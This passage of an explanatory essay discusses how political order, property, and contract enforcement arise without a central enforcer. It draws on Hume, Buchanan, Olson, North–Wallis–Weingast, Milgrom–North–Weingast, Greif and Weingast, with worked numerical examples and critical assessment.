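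David Hume had drawn a similar conclusion in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but no duties of justice toward them, and that they could own nothing against our will. He added that Europeans had imagined they had this kind of superiority over the Indians, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

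Buchanan's bargain is more plausible than a contract among equals because it accounts for the differences in power that real settlements reflect. But people who pose no threat gain nothing from it. A slave's agreement shows only that the alternative was worse, not that the rule benefits everyone, which is what agreement was supposed to show. Anyone who objects to the slave contract, as Buchanan presumably did, needs Hume's "humanity" or some other principle from outside the bargain.

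Two people can enforce a treaty between themselves because each knows that if he cheats, the other will too. In a community of a hundred, one thief hardly affects how the rest behave, and most of them have no direct interest in punishing him. Buchanan therefore has the community appoint an outside enforcer, but he concedes that its members have no obvious way to restrain the enforcer.

### Gold miners and laboratory thieves

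*Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009) lists the struggle between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush as an example of anarchy. The economist John Umbeck studied this struggle in *Might Makes Rights* (1981). Workers found gold in January 1848, just as the United States was taking California from Mexico. The American military governor abolished Mexican mining law without replacing it, and many of his soldiers deserted to dig. Miners commonly carried guns, which made one man roughly as dangerous as another. Umbeck reasoned that each could therefore hold land of about the same value. He expected claims within a camp to be equal in size, and claims on richer ground to be smaller because more men would be willing to fight for it.

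Umbeck compared these predictions with the rules that miners wrote for their own districts and found that they fitted well. The miners mostly agreed on claims instead of fighting over them. But people who thought equal shares were fair would have written much the same rules, so we can't tell from the rules whether the miners were motivated by fear or fairness. Events outside the camps support Umbeck's emphasis on force more clearly. Settlers and militias killed thousands of Native Californians, who had lived on the land first but lacked the means to defend it.

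In a laboratory, researchers can decide who is able to steal and from whom. Bart Wilson and co-authors, including Vernon Smith, have built small computer economies in which participants produce goods, talk in chat rooms and can take each other's goods. In *Go West Young Man* (2013), Taylor Jaworski and Wilson let participants move between three regions. Groups without secure property were poorer. The participants most interested in establishing property tended to migrate. They nearly eliminated theft in their new region and prospered, while the people they left behind stayed poor.

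This is good evidence that people who can choose their neighbours can create property by convention, without an enforcer. It is weaker evidence that anarchy turns thieves into producers, because the migrants selected themselves. Adam Smith (a present-day economist), David Skarbek and Wilson found less reason for optimism in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012). They gave participants a commodity to use for earning money, plundering others or protecting themselves. Some participants could form groups and pool their resources, as people might do to set up a protective association. Allowing groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse.

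### The stationary bandit

Order can also begin without any agreement. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson contrasted bandits who move from place to place with a bandit who settles in one place. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. The villagers foresee this and grow little. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out has a reason to take less, because he will be there for the next harvest.

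Suppose the villagers grow 100(1 − *t*) sacks when they expect to lose a share *t* of the crop. If they expect to lose everything, they grow nothing. A settled bandit collects 100*t*(1 − *t*) sacks, which is largest when *t* is one half. The harvest is then 50 sacks, which he and the villagers split evenly. He will also repair an irrigation ditch whenever a sack spent on it adds more than two sacks to the harvest, because he gets half of the increase. The villagers are better off than under a roving bandit, even though the settled bandit cares no more for them. Olson saw such theft as the beginning of taxation and government.

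The argument depends on how long the bandit expects to stay. If he thinks a rival will overthrow him before the next harvest, he should seize the seed corn too. The argument also treats the ruler as one man, which North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, call a basic flaw. Nobody is strong enough to hold a country alone, so every ruler depends on other people who can fight. An account of order has to explain why they don't fight him or each other.

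### How limited access buys peace

North and his co-authors begin with two specialists in violence who live near each other, each with a small group of clients. The greatest danger to each is the other, and whichever disarms first may be killed. They can still make peace if each recognizes the other's control over certain land, workers and trade. People produce more in peacetime, so both men earn rents that war would reduce. Each can believe the other's promise because he can see that the other would lose rents by breaking it. They stay armed, partly to balance each other and partly to intimidate their clients.

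Suppose two commanders each hold the only licence to trade through one port, and each earns a rent of 20 a year from it. If they fight, each spends 3 on the war, and the winner gets both ports, which together will be worth 30 a year after the damage. With even odds, fighting is worth 15 − 3 = 12 to each, less than the 20 each earns in peace, so both prefer peace.

North and colleagues call such an arrangement a limited access order, or the natural state, and think it has been the usual form of large society for about ten thousand years. A coalition of powerful people gives only its members and their clients access to land, trade, education and worship and, above all, the right to form organizations. These restrictions make each member's privileges valuable enough to keep him peaceful. Licences and monopolies that look like corruption may therefore help prevent civil war.

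If an outside lender insists on opening both ports to all traders, competition may cut each commander's rent from 20 to 5. But if the winner of a war could close the ports again, fighting is still worth 12, so both commanders now prefer it to peace. North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) use this reasoning in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* to explain why reforms that work in rich countries often fail elsewhere. Competition, markets and elections threaten the rents that maintain order, and ordinary people may resist the reforms along with the elite because they fear the disorder that would follow.

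The peace can also break down without any reform. If one commander acquires better guns and his chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, fighting becomes worth 24 − 3 = 21 to him, so he'll demand more than his current 20. The other commander would now expect only 3 from fighting, so a new division of 25 and 15 would satisfy both. But they have to agree on how the balance has shifted, and sometimes they won't. North and colleagues list population growth, bad weather, economic cycles, new technology and foreign threats among the shocks that can force such a renegotiation. Coalitions therefore change often, but the system of privilege usually survives because the next coalition rebuilds it.

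*Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw, 2016) argues that the peace may be weaker than this. North, Wallis and Weingast assume that people who can organize violence prefer to belong to the coalition. In the paper's model, each such person chooses between joining the coalition and operating alone as a warlord. A member has secure access to a share of production, so he may gain by taking less now and letting production grow. A warlord lacks that security, so he takes as much as he can. For example, a member might take 30 sacks from a harvest of 100, while a warlord in the same valley takes 42 from a harvest that has fallen to 70. The member would do better as a warlord, even though the valley would produce less. In the model, people keep switching between the two roles until members and warlords receive the same amount.

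This explains the instability of such societies better than bad luck alone does. But it comes from a simplified model with identical specialists and no foreign neighbours. Van Bavel and colleagues also argue that North, Wallis and Weingast overlook organizations that people build from below without depending on the state, and therefore date the growth of organizations too late.

### The conditions for open access

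In an open access order, nearly all citizens may form firms, parties and other organizations, and the state enforces these organizations' contracts as it does anyone else's. In *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) date the transition to open access to the last century or two and write that its results include elections, constitutional limits on government and impartial law. Only about two dozen countries have completed the transition.

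They name three "doorstep conditions" that a limited access order must meet first, which Gray (2015) summarizes in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*. Members of the elite must be subject to law in their dealings with one another. There must be public and private organizations that outlive the people who run them. Control of the military must be consolidated, so that no faction keeps its own army.

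Each condition removes a reason to fight. If a court can settle a dispute over the ports, the commanders don't have to settle it by force. If the licence belongs to a company that survives its founder, his death doesn't start a struggle over who inherits it. If neither commander has troops, neither can fight a war worth 12, and even a rent of 5 is enough to keep them peaceful. The order of reforms matters because opening the ports is much less dangerous once these conditions are in place.

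The doorstep conditions don't guarantee the rest of the transition. According to Gray's summary, it depends on enough independent organizations gaining a stake in impersonal rules, which apply to people regardless of who they are. For example, a trading company that wants to sell its shares to strangers has a reason to support courts that will protect strangers.

Once access is open, competition helps keep it open. A firm that earns a large rent attracts competitors who reduce that rent, and a government that hands out privileges gives the people it excludes a reason to organize against it. Officials who want to keep office therefore have an interest in respecting constitutional rules. North and colleagues also argue that open politics and open markets support each other, and that neither lasts long without the other. If a few families control the economy, they have the means to control elections,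 and a closed government can decide who may trade.

Kling, in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, concludes that outsiders can't impose open access on a country whose armed groups won't give up violence, and that a small, weak state could not protect the wealth its citizens create. Schofield (2010), in *Social orders*, adds that population pressure on land in poor countries, particularly in Africa, is likely to bring to power autocrats who are willing to take great risks and will block any move to open access.

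The theory fits many cases, partly because its categories are broad. North and colleagues place all low- and middle-income countries in the limited access group, so the wealth of open access countries can't by itself support the theory. Van Bavel and colleagues note that North, Wallis and Weingast chose not to offer a formal model or testable hypotheses in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the book that set out the theory in full.

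Gray objects that North and colleagues still judge every society against an ideal of competitive markets without rents, which she regards as a remnant of the standard economics they claim to have left behind. She also argues that they ignore how controlling violence affects people's rights and freedom. The second criticism is more serious, because their limited access category includes both Tudor Britain and Uganda under Idi Amin, and the advice to support stable pacts among elites could favour whichever armed men are hardest to remove. North and colleagues could reply that people who may be killed at any time have little use for other rights. That is true, but a mediator couldn't use it to choose between several pacts that would all keep the peace when some would leave most of the population with no rights.

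## How do property, contracts and courts let strangers trade?

Two farmers who have stopped raiding each other can swap wheat for wool across the fence. Selling to a stranger in a distant town is harder, even if nobody robs the farmer on the way. The buyer can't see whether the grain at the bottom of the sacks is sound, and the farmer can't be sure of payment once the sacks have left. Douglass North argued in his 1990 book that the failure to develop cheap, effective ways to enforce contracts was the most important cause of economic stagnation, past and present. Strangers who want to trade need both secure property and enforceable contracts, though economists still argue over which matters more for growth.

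### Why gains from trade go unrealized

In practice, a trade takes place only if the buyer values a good more than the seller does by enough to cover the transaction costs. The simplest economic models leave these costs out. North focuses on the costs of measurement and enforcement.

Measurement is difficult because people rarely pay for exactly what they want. In North's example, a shopper pays by the orange but wants juice, flavour and vitamin C. The grocer counts oranges because counting is easy, so he can gain by selling dry ones. Enforcement is difficult because one side usually has to perform first. A buyer also needs to know that the seller owns what he is selling. In North's example of a house sale, a buyer who fears that somebody else has a claim on the house will offer less for it.

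Suppose a horse is worth 70 to its owner and 100 to a stranger. The stranger would have to spend 10 on a vet, 8 on finding out whether the horse is stolen, and 15 on someone to hold the money until delivery. These costs total 33, more than the gain of 30, so the trade doesn't happen. If the county opens a register of brands that cuts the cost of checking ownership from 8 to 2, the total falls to 27 and the trade goes ahead.

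North described three ways in which people have kept such costs down, roughly in historical order. The first is personal exchange, in which neighbours deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's habits. Transaction costs are low, but a village is too small a market for anyone to specialize much, so goods are expensive to produce. As trade spread over longer distances, merchants relied on relatives, hostages, shared religion and codes of conduct. In the third, which North considered essential to modern economies, a third party such as a state court enforces agreements between people who know nothing about each other. He didn't think any society had made this work perfectly.

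### What future trade is worth

Personal exchange works because a cheat loses future business. Suppose two traders deal with each other once every period, and each earns 10 from honest trade. Either could cheat and gain an extra 50 once, but his partner would never deal with him again. Each values income one period away at 0.9 of the same income today, partly because he is impatient and partly because something may end the relationship. This figure is his discount factor. His future trade is then worth

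10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

He would lose 90 to gain 50, so he stays honest. In general, if honest trade earns *v* a period, cheating brings a one-time gain of *g* and the discount factor is *δ*, a trader does at least as well by staying honest when *vδ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least *g*. With these figures, *δ* has to be at least 0.83.

If the same two traders meet only every tenth period, income from the next meeting is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the same income today, and all their future meetings together are worth about 5. Cheating is then more profitable than trading honestly, even though neither trader has become less scrupulous.

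But a trader who meets each partner every tenth period may still trade every period by rotating among ten partners. If all ten learn that he cheated one of them and refuse to deal with him afterwards, he again loses 90, so sharing information restores the deterrent. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove a general version of this result that holds however rarely any particular pair of traders meets.

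However, news of cheating deters a trader only if it reaches nearly everyone he might deal with. Honest trade is worth 100 to him in total, 10 now and 90 later. If he cheats, he gets 60 now and can get another 60 from every later partner who hasn't heard. If a share *u* of them haven't heard, cheating is worth 60 + 540*u*, which exceeds 100 once *u* is above about 7 per cent. The warning must therefore reach about 93 per cent of his potential partners, and even then it fails if he can come back under a new name, because nobody will connect it to him.

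A boycott also hurts the merchants who take part, because a merchant who has never been cheated gives up 10 when he turns a known cheat away. In the scheme that Milgrom and colleagues analyse, he does so because the others would punish him too if he didn't. This works only if merchants know who has dealt with cheats as well as who has cheated. If nobody knows anything about a partner's past and no two traders meet twice, everybody cheats.

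### The law merchant

Milgrom, North and Weingast wanted to explain how medieval merchants overcame this problem. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, traders from all over Europe met at the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. They often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. Merchants developed their own commercial rules, known as the law merchant, and the judges came from their ranks. It is not obvious why merchants paid what a judge ordered when he could do little to them once they had gone home, or why they needed a judge if other merchants could force payment by refusing to trade.

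Milgrom and colleagues answer that the judge made the boycott work by keeping records. In their model, each trade has five steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to ask whether his partner has an unpaid judgment (the query).
2. They trade, and each either keeps his promises or cheats.
3. A victim may pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made a query beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
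5. The cheat decides whether to pay, and the judge records it if he doesn't.

Add to the earlier figures a fee of 1 for a query, a cost of 20 for a complaint and an award of 60. Honest trade now earns 9 a period after the fee, so future trade is worth 81. A trader then compares his options like this:

| His decision | If he follows the system | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Pays 1 and gets an honest trade worth 10 | Saves 1, but his partner won't deal honestly with him |
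| Trade | Earns 10 | Earns 60 and then pays 60 in damages |
| Appeal if cheated | Pays 20 and collects 60 | Saves 20 and recovers nothing |
| Pay damages | Pays 60 and keeps future trade worth 81 | Keeps 60 and loses future trade worth 81 |

In the model, only a trader who has queried his partner's record can bring a complaint against him. A trader who skips the query fee has no remedy if his partner cheats him, and his partner knows it. This gives each trader a reason to pay the fee, even though checking a stranger's record mainly protects other people, by deterring the stranger from cheating them.

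The size of the award matters too. It must cost the cheat at least 50, or he would cheat and pay up cheerfully. It must bring the victim at least 20, or he wouldn't complain. And it can't cost the cheat more than 81, or he would refuse to pay, and the victim would foresee this and not bother to complain. Milgrom and colleagues combine these conditions, counting the profit from an honest trade as 1:

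(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)].

Here *Q* is the query fee, *α* is what a cheat earns from an honest partner, *C* is the cost of a complaint and *J* is the award. Paying *J* costs the cheat *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because a merchant whose wealth is in land far away can lose a good deal when he sells it. If half of what he gives up is lost this way, an award of 60 costs him 120, and he will refuse to pay. An award of 35 would still work because it costs him only 70. But if a complaint cost 45 instead of 20, no award would work, because the victim would need an award of at least 45 and the cheat would refuse to pay one above about 40.

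The system can work despite high costs when trade is frequent. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any damages is lost in transfer. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is still each trader's best choice. Since nobody cheats, nobody complains, and traders pay only the query fee. A court that works perfectly in this model hears no cases, so it is difficult for historians to judge a court by counting its disputes.

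A dishonest judge could threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader paid him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may do best to refuse, since he expects that paying once would bring further demands at every later trade. He then stays away from that day's trade, and the judge loses his fee. They admit that it is harder to stop a real cheat from paying the judge to hide a judgment against him, because both the cheat and the judge gain.

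A state can seize a debtor's goods or jail him, so traders no longer need to check each other's records. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that enforcement was already possible before states provided it, but that states made it cheaper. This saving grows with the volume of trade. Their argument assumes that public courts cost about as much to run as private ones, and they add that a full comparison must allow for corruption in public courts.

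### Was there a law merchant?

The Champagne fairs partly resembled the model. Merchants there did not have to make queries, but the fairs controlled entry, so they could presume that anyone inside had paid any judgment against him. According to Milgrom and colleagues, judges had to keep their awards below what a merchant would lose by never returning. They concede that the model doesn't explain how news of cheating travelled from one trading centre to another.

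Other historians doubt that the fairs depended on private judges. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie found that public institutions enforced contracts, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of public authorities. A review on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions research that questions whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

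These objections seriously weaken the historical account but matter much less for the theory. Even in Milgrom, North and Weingast's account, the fair imprisoned cheats it caught on the spot, and the local lord could appoint the judges and tax the deals, so it is a poor example of trade without public power. But the model still shows how records can give people a reason to pay a judgment when nobody can force them to, whether the judge works for the merchants or for a count.

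### The Maghribi traders

The best-known case of enforcement by reputation is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Each sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal them, lie about the price they fetched or neglect them. Many of the traders' letters survive because they left them in the Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

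Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, concluded from these letters that the traders formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of the rest. Merchants didn't have to punish those who ignored the boycott, because each had his own reason to join it. An agent with a good reputation would lose all his future work by cheating, which in the figures above means giving up 90 to gain 50. If only one merchant still employs a disgraced agent, every tenth period, the agent has only about 5 to lose, so he will probably cheat again. As long as merchants expect each other to avoid him, each does best to avoid him too.

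Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts informally. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answered them document by document.

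One dispute concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi merchant's money. He complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". Edwards and Ogilvie pointed out that the letter mentions a court. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather, and that the translator had made it sound like a court of law. Greif also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who writes that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network of associates. This supports Greif, but it also shows a weakness of enforcement by reputation, since even a false rumour can ruin a trader.

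In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused his agent in Tunisia of keeping the proceeds of a sale. People who owed the agent money then withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie took this as evidence of a working legal system because the merchant had gone to court. Greif noted that the merchant had appealed several times without getting his money, and had threatened to publicize the agent's conduct to Jewish communities "in east and west". The merchant seems to have used the court partly to publicize his accusation. On this reading, the court helped reputation work among the traders, much as the judge does in the law merchant model.

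Greif also found at most four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cited. Only about 2 per cent of the agents in his sample were Muslims, whereas non-Genoese carried or sent at least 18 per cent of the trade that merchants in Genoa entrusted to agents between 1155 and 1164. He treats this as evidence that the Maghribis kept mostly to their own group. The comparison is suggestive but uneven, because the first figure is a share of agents and the second is a share of the value sent. A Muslim was also more of an outsider to a Jewish trader than a merchant from a neighbouring Italian town was to a Genoese.

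Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the low number of lawsuits in the Geniza reflected a bias in what was kept there. People put papers there because they might contain the name of God in Hebrew letters, so cases from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, would often be missing. Greif answered that Jews took most civil cases to Jewish courts and that the Geniza contains many Arabic papers. He also found thirteen cases about the estates of agents who had died abroad and only six about agents' conduct, even though a merchant hired agents throughout his life and could leave only one estate.

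Greif concedes that the number of lawsuits can't settle the matter, since there would be few whether the court was effective enough to deter disputes or too useless to attract them. His better evidence is that the Jewish court had trouble reaching people who moved away and awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. In one case, a merchant waited about ten years before suing a partner who had been avoiding him. When the remedy is this poor, victims have little reason to complain, so agents who know this don't have much to fear from a lawsuit.

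Greif has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether reputation mattered beyond the two people in a deal. Goldberg, whose work Edwards and Ogilvie also use, concluded that the merchant community did much of the enforcing, especially in relations with agents. But the traders also had courts authorized by the state, and merchants often sat in them as lay judges. Wallis (2008) argues more generally in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* that groups like the Maghribis form within larger societies, where outsiders may enforce some of their arrangements.

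### Norms and path dependence

Greif's theory also explains why two trading communities might develop differently even if they start with the same written law. Merchants who expect everyone to shun a cheat shun him too, while those who expect only the victim to care hire him, because they can't predict from his treatment of others how he will treat them. Either expectation therefore leads merchants to behave in ways that confirm it. Greif thinks that the Maghribis expected everyone to shun a cheat and the Genoese expected only the victim to care. Since the Genoese couldn't rely on a general boycott, they turned to written contracts, courts and lasting family firms, which later made it easier to deal with outsiders.

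North called such expectations and habits informal constraints, and thought they often outlast the formal rules around them. A legislature can repeal a statute quickly, but it can't make people stop believing that their neighbours will cheat. North noted that in the nineteenth century several Latin American countries adopted constitutions modelled on the US constitution and got very different results.

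North described the slow pace of such change as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices limit later ones. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, which people keep using because they have learned to type on it. He thought organizations built around the existing rules, like his pirate crews, slow change further because they have a reason to defend those rules. Wallis adds that beliefs, rules and prices persist because each is tied to the others, so it is hard to change one alone.

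The contrast between Genoa and the Maghribis is weaker evidence for this than it might appear. Genoa was a self-governing city with its own courts, while the Maghribis were a minority under Muslim rulers, so the difference may have come from political power as much as from culture. Greif replies that the Genoese did not publicize cheating even when their legal system was ineffective. His main evidence is a study of sixteenth-century letters, written about five hundred years after the Maghribi ones, so it is weak evidence of how the difference began.

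*Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange in Long-Distance Trade*, by Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson (2008), reports an experiment in another of the small computer economies described earlier. Participants lived in three separate villages and could obtain one of three goods only from abroad, so they had to build a trading network between villages. The experimenters varied whether participants had previously experienced enforced property rights. Those with a history of unenforced rights were worse at forming the personal arrangements that specialization required, and gained less from long-distance trade.

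This result supports North's claim that past rules affect how people use new opportunities. It also suggests that impersonal trade grows out of personal trust rather than simply replacing it. But the participants' history lasted for only part of an experiment, so we can't infer how long such effects last in a real society.

### The size of the transaction sector

John Wallis and North tried to measure how much of an economy goes into making exchange possible. In *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870–1970* (1986), they added up the output of industries that mainly arrange exchange, such as banking, insurance, real estate and shops. They then added the pay of managers, clerks, accountants, lawyers and others who do similar work inside other firms, and government spending on services such as courts and police. The total rose from about a quarter of US national output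 in 1870 to between 47 and 55 per cent in 1970, depending on what they included.

The share of output spent on transacting can rise even as each trade gets cheaper. Suppose an economy produces 2,000 and makes 100 trades that cost 5 each. Transacting takes a quarter of output. Later the economy produces 4,000 and makes 1,000 trades that cost 2 each. Transacting now takes half of output, although the cost of a trade has fallen by 60 per cent. North read the American figures in roughly this way. As people specialized, they traded more with strangers, and the workers who arranged those trades helped to make the specialization possible.

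The estimate covers only paid services, so it leaves out the hours buyers spend comparing prices or waiting in queues. It also leaves out trades, like the sale of the horse, that never took place because transacting would have cost too much. A country with ineffective courts may therefore have a small transaction sector because its people have given up trading with strangers. Some of the spending Wallis and North counted may also have been wasteful, since the total includes a lawyer's fee whether he drafts a contract that both sides want or helps one of them escape it.

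## Who makes the enforcer of the rules obey them?

The watchman who guards the two farmers' harvest could take it himself. The farmers could hire a second watchman to guard against the first, but however many enforcers they add, there is no one to make the last one obey the rules.

Constitutional economists often compare a constitution to the rope that held Ulysses to his mast. He wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks, so he had his crew tie him up, plug their ears and row on. Van den Hauwe (1999), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy and Law and Economics*, follows Geoffrey Brennan and Hartmut Kliemt in warning that the comparison has limits, because a society has no outside help like Ulysses' rope and a crew who couldn't hear the song. The people who would enforce its constitution are also tempted to break it. A society therefore has to look for rules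 that most people find it in their interest to keep and enforce most of the time.

The regress can end if the watchman restrains the farmers and the farmers, acting together, restrain the watchman. A rule is self-enforcing when each player does best by following it, given that the others follow it and punish breaches. Game theorists call such a pattern an equilibrium, since nobody can do better by changing his own conduct alone. On this view, lasting rules are equilibria of a larger game in which the enforcers are also players. *Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights* defines a sovereign this way, as a party to a political bargain that does not depend on third-party enforcement.

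### When subjects police their ruler

A ruler needs some support but rarely everyone's, so he can rob one group while the others do nothing. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) therefore treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

The following figures are an illustration, not Weingast's own. Landowners and merchants each have 10 a year, and the ruler seizes 4 from the merchants. If both groups resist, they recover the money at a cost of 1 to each group. A group that resists alone fails and loses 3. In each cell, the landowners' result comes first:

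| | Merchants accept | Merchants resist |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners accept | 10, 6 | 10, 3 |
| Landowners resist | 7, 6 | 9, 9 |

The landowners do better by staying out, whatever the merchants do. The merchants can see this, so they accept the loss.

The calculation changes if both groups expect to live under this ruler for years. Suppose that without mutual help he robs one group or the other each year, at random, so each loses 2 a year on average. With the traders' discount factor of 0.9, a group's discounted future losses add up to 18. The landowners will therefore give up 1 to help the merchants this year if the merchants would otherwise refuse to help them in later years. A ruler who foresees this leaves both groups alone, and neither has to give up anything.

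But the same game has worse equilibria. If each group expects the other to stay out, both stay out, and both expectations turn out to be correct. The ruler can also favor one group. If he robs the merchants every year and gives the landowners 1 of the 4 he takes, the landowners have 11 a year and would lose by restraining him. Weingast stresses that citizens find it hard to resolve such asymmetries without some central device.

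Citizens also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose the ruler doubles the salt duty instead of raiding warehouses. The merchants call it theft, but the landowners may think it an ordinary tax. If the merchants resist, they end with 9 if the landowners join them and 3 if they don't. If they give in, they end with 6. They will therefore resist only if they think it more likely than not that the landowners see the duty as they do. A written limit helps by settling in advance what counts as a violation. "Only parliament may raise a duty" is much easier to police than "duties shall be fair", even if every citizen would fight for either.

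Russell Hardin had drawn the general conclusion in his 1989 essay *Why a Constitution?* A contract governs an exchange in which each side may want to cheat, so it needs a court to enforce it. A constitution can't depend on courts in the same way, because it sets them up. Hardin thought that people keep to a constitution because everyone else has organized their affairs around it, and because moving millions of people to another arrangement at once is very difficult. They only have to go along with it, whether or not they ever agreed to it.

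Hardin's account avoids Hume's objection that hardly anyone ever consented to a government, but it gives up what Buchanan wanted from consent, which was evidence that a constitution is good for everyone under it. An American slave in 1790 who did not revolt was going along with the constitution in Hardin's sense, because he couldn't expect enough others to rise with him. Hardin can explain why the constitution lasted, but that doesn't show it was good for the slave.

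### Law without a central enforcer

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Weingast extended this reasoning from constitutions to law in general. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they complain that most social scientists take for granted a government able to punish, which doesn't help anyone trying to build the rule of law where it doesn't exist. Their model has two buyers and one seller, who may benefit himself at a buyer's expense. A buyer can punish him only by refusing to deal with him for one period, and this deters him only when both buyers do it.

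Each buyer has their own view of what counts as a breach of contract, which the other buyer can't observe. One might object to late delivery and the other to poor quality. The buyers therefore need a public source that says which conduct is a breach, such as a court, a guild or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. This source only has to tell the buyers when to boycott together, so it doesn't need any power to punish.

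A buyer who joins a boycott on someone else's behalf loses money, as did the merchants who turned away a known cheat. She will join only if the common standard protects her often enough from conduct she objects to. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that this isn't a pure coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because a buyer can prefer disorder to a standard that ignores her interests.

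They then derive features that legal philosophers usually defend on moral grounds. The rulings must be public, clear, consistent and stable, since a buyer who is unsure whether the other will join her won't boycott. Some authority must settle ambiguities. Because no code can cover every case in advance, the rules must be general enough for people to reason from them to new cases, and the reasoning must not depend on who does it. A buyer must also be able to present evidence and arguments when a new situation arises.

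The model explains well why secret or erratic law fails even when many police enforce it. Its account of equality before the law is less reassuring. Hadfield and Weingast derive "universality" from the need to keep both buyers in the boycott, and they note that it covers only people whose help is essential to enforcement. Everyone else is no better protected than the weak creatures Hume imagined. *The logic of commitment* gives equality a larger role, arguing that when the law is equal, people can sustain a commitment to the legal system under many different institutions. It checks this argument with a computer simulation.

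### Are rules only patterns of behaviour?

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson rejects the idea that one can describe a rule completely by describing what people do, as one might if rules were equilibria. He defines institutions as systems of established social rules that structure interaction, and insists that rules guide conduct and set out what people ought to do. On a road with a limit of 70, most drivers may do 75, yet they know the limit and slow down when they see a police car. An observer who recorded only speeds would get a figure of 75 and miss that the drivers were breaking a rule.

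Cyril Hédoin, an economist who draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, raises the problem of applying a rule to new cases. Suppose a village has always let widows graze their cows free. The rule might concern widows, poor people, or households with one adult, and every past case fits all three. If a poor bachelor wants to graze his cow, past cases don't determine whether he must pay. Hédoin argues that players must share a way of reasoning about their situation before they can follow a rule at all. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need much the same thing to predict how a court will treat a new kind of case.

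In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015), Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala tried to combine the two views by describing institutions as rules in equilibrium. For example, two herding peoples who would both lose by fighting over pasture might treat a river as the border. "Graze north of the river, not south" is both a description of the pattern and an instruction to herders, but it is an institution only because each people does best by following it while the other does. Some animals also settle contests by simple cues, such as which of them reached a place first, but humans can put the rule into words, so they can discuss it and invent another.

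This seems the best of the three accounts for present purposes. It separates the written speed limit from the rule that actually governs how people drive, and it explains why people write limits down. It has more trouble explaining why some people obey a rule to their own disadvantage when nobody is watching, unless conscience counts as one of the payoffs.

It also leaves a real distinction between rules and play. A single herder has to take the border as given, and a single driver the side of the road, because neither can change what everyone else expects of him. Choosing a rule means changing many people's expectations at once. Sweden did this in 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one morning. The government needed little force, since no driver wanted to be the only one still on the left. But people can't pick any rule and add an enforcer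 afterwards, as they could in Buchanan's framework. They can choose only among rules that the players, including the strongest, will have reason to keep.

### The settlement of 1688

This limit made it hard for kings to borrow money. The stronger a king was, the harder it was to force him to repay, and the riskier it was to lend to him. He needed to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that will still be in the maker's interest to keep when it comes due. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that English kings couldn't do this until Parliament rebuilt the constitution after the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

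A king may repay a loan to protect his reputation, but North and Weingast think this motive fails when it matters most. Suppose he owes 100 and access to new loans is worth 15 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, his future loans are worth 135, so he repays. In a war that may cost him his throne, the factor might fall to 0.8. His future loans are then worth only 60, so he keeps the 100. A new source of money can have the same effect. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale.

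The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. They spent more than they received, sold Crown lands to cover the gap and extracted loans by threat. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan every year. They waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

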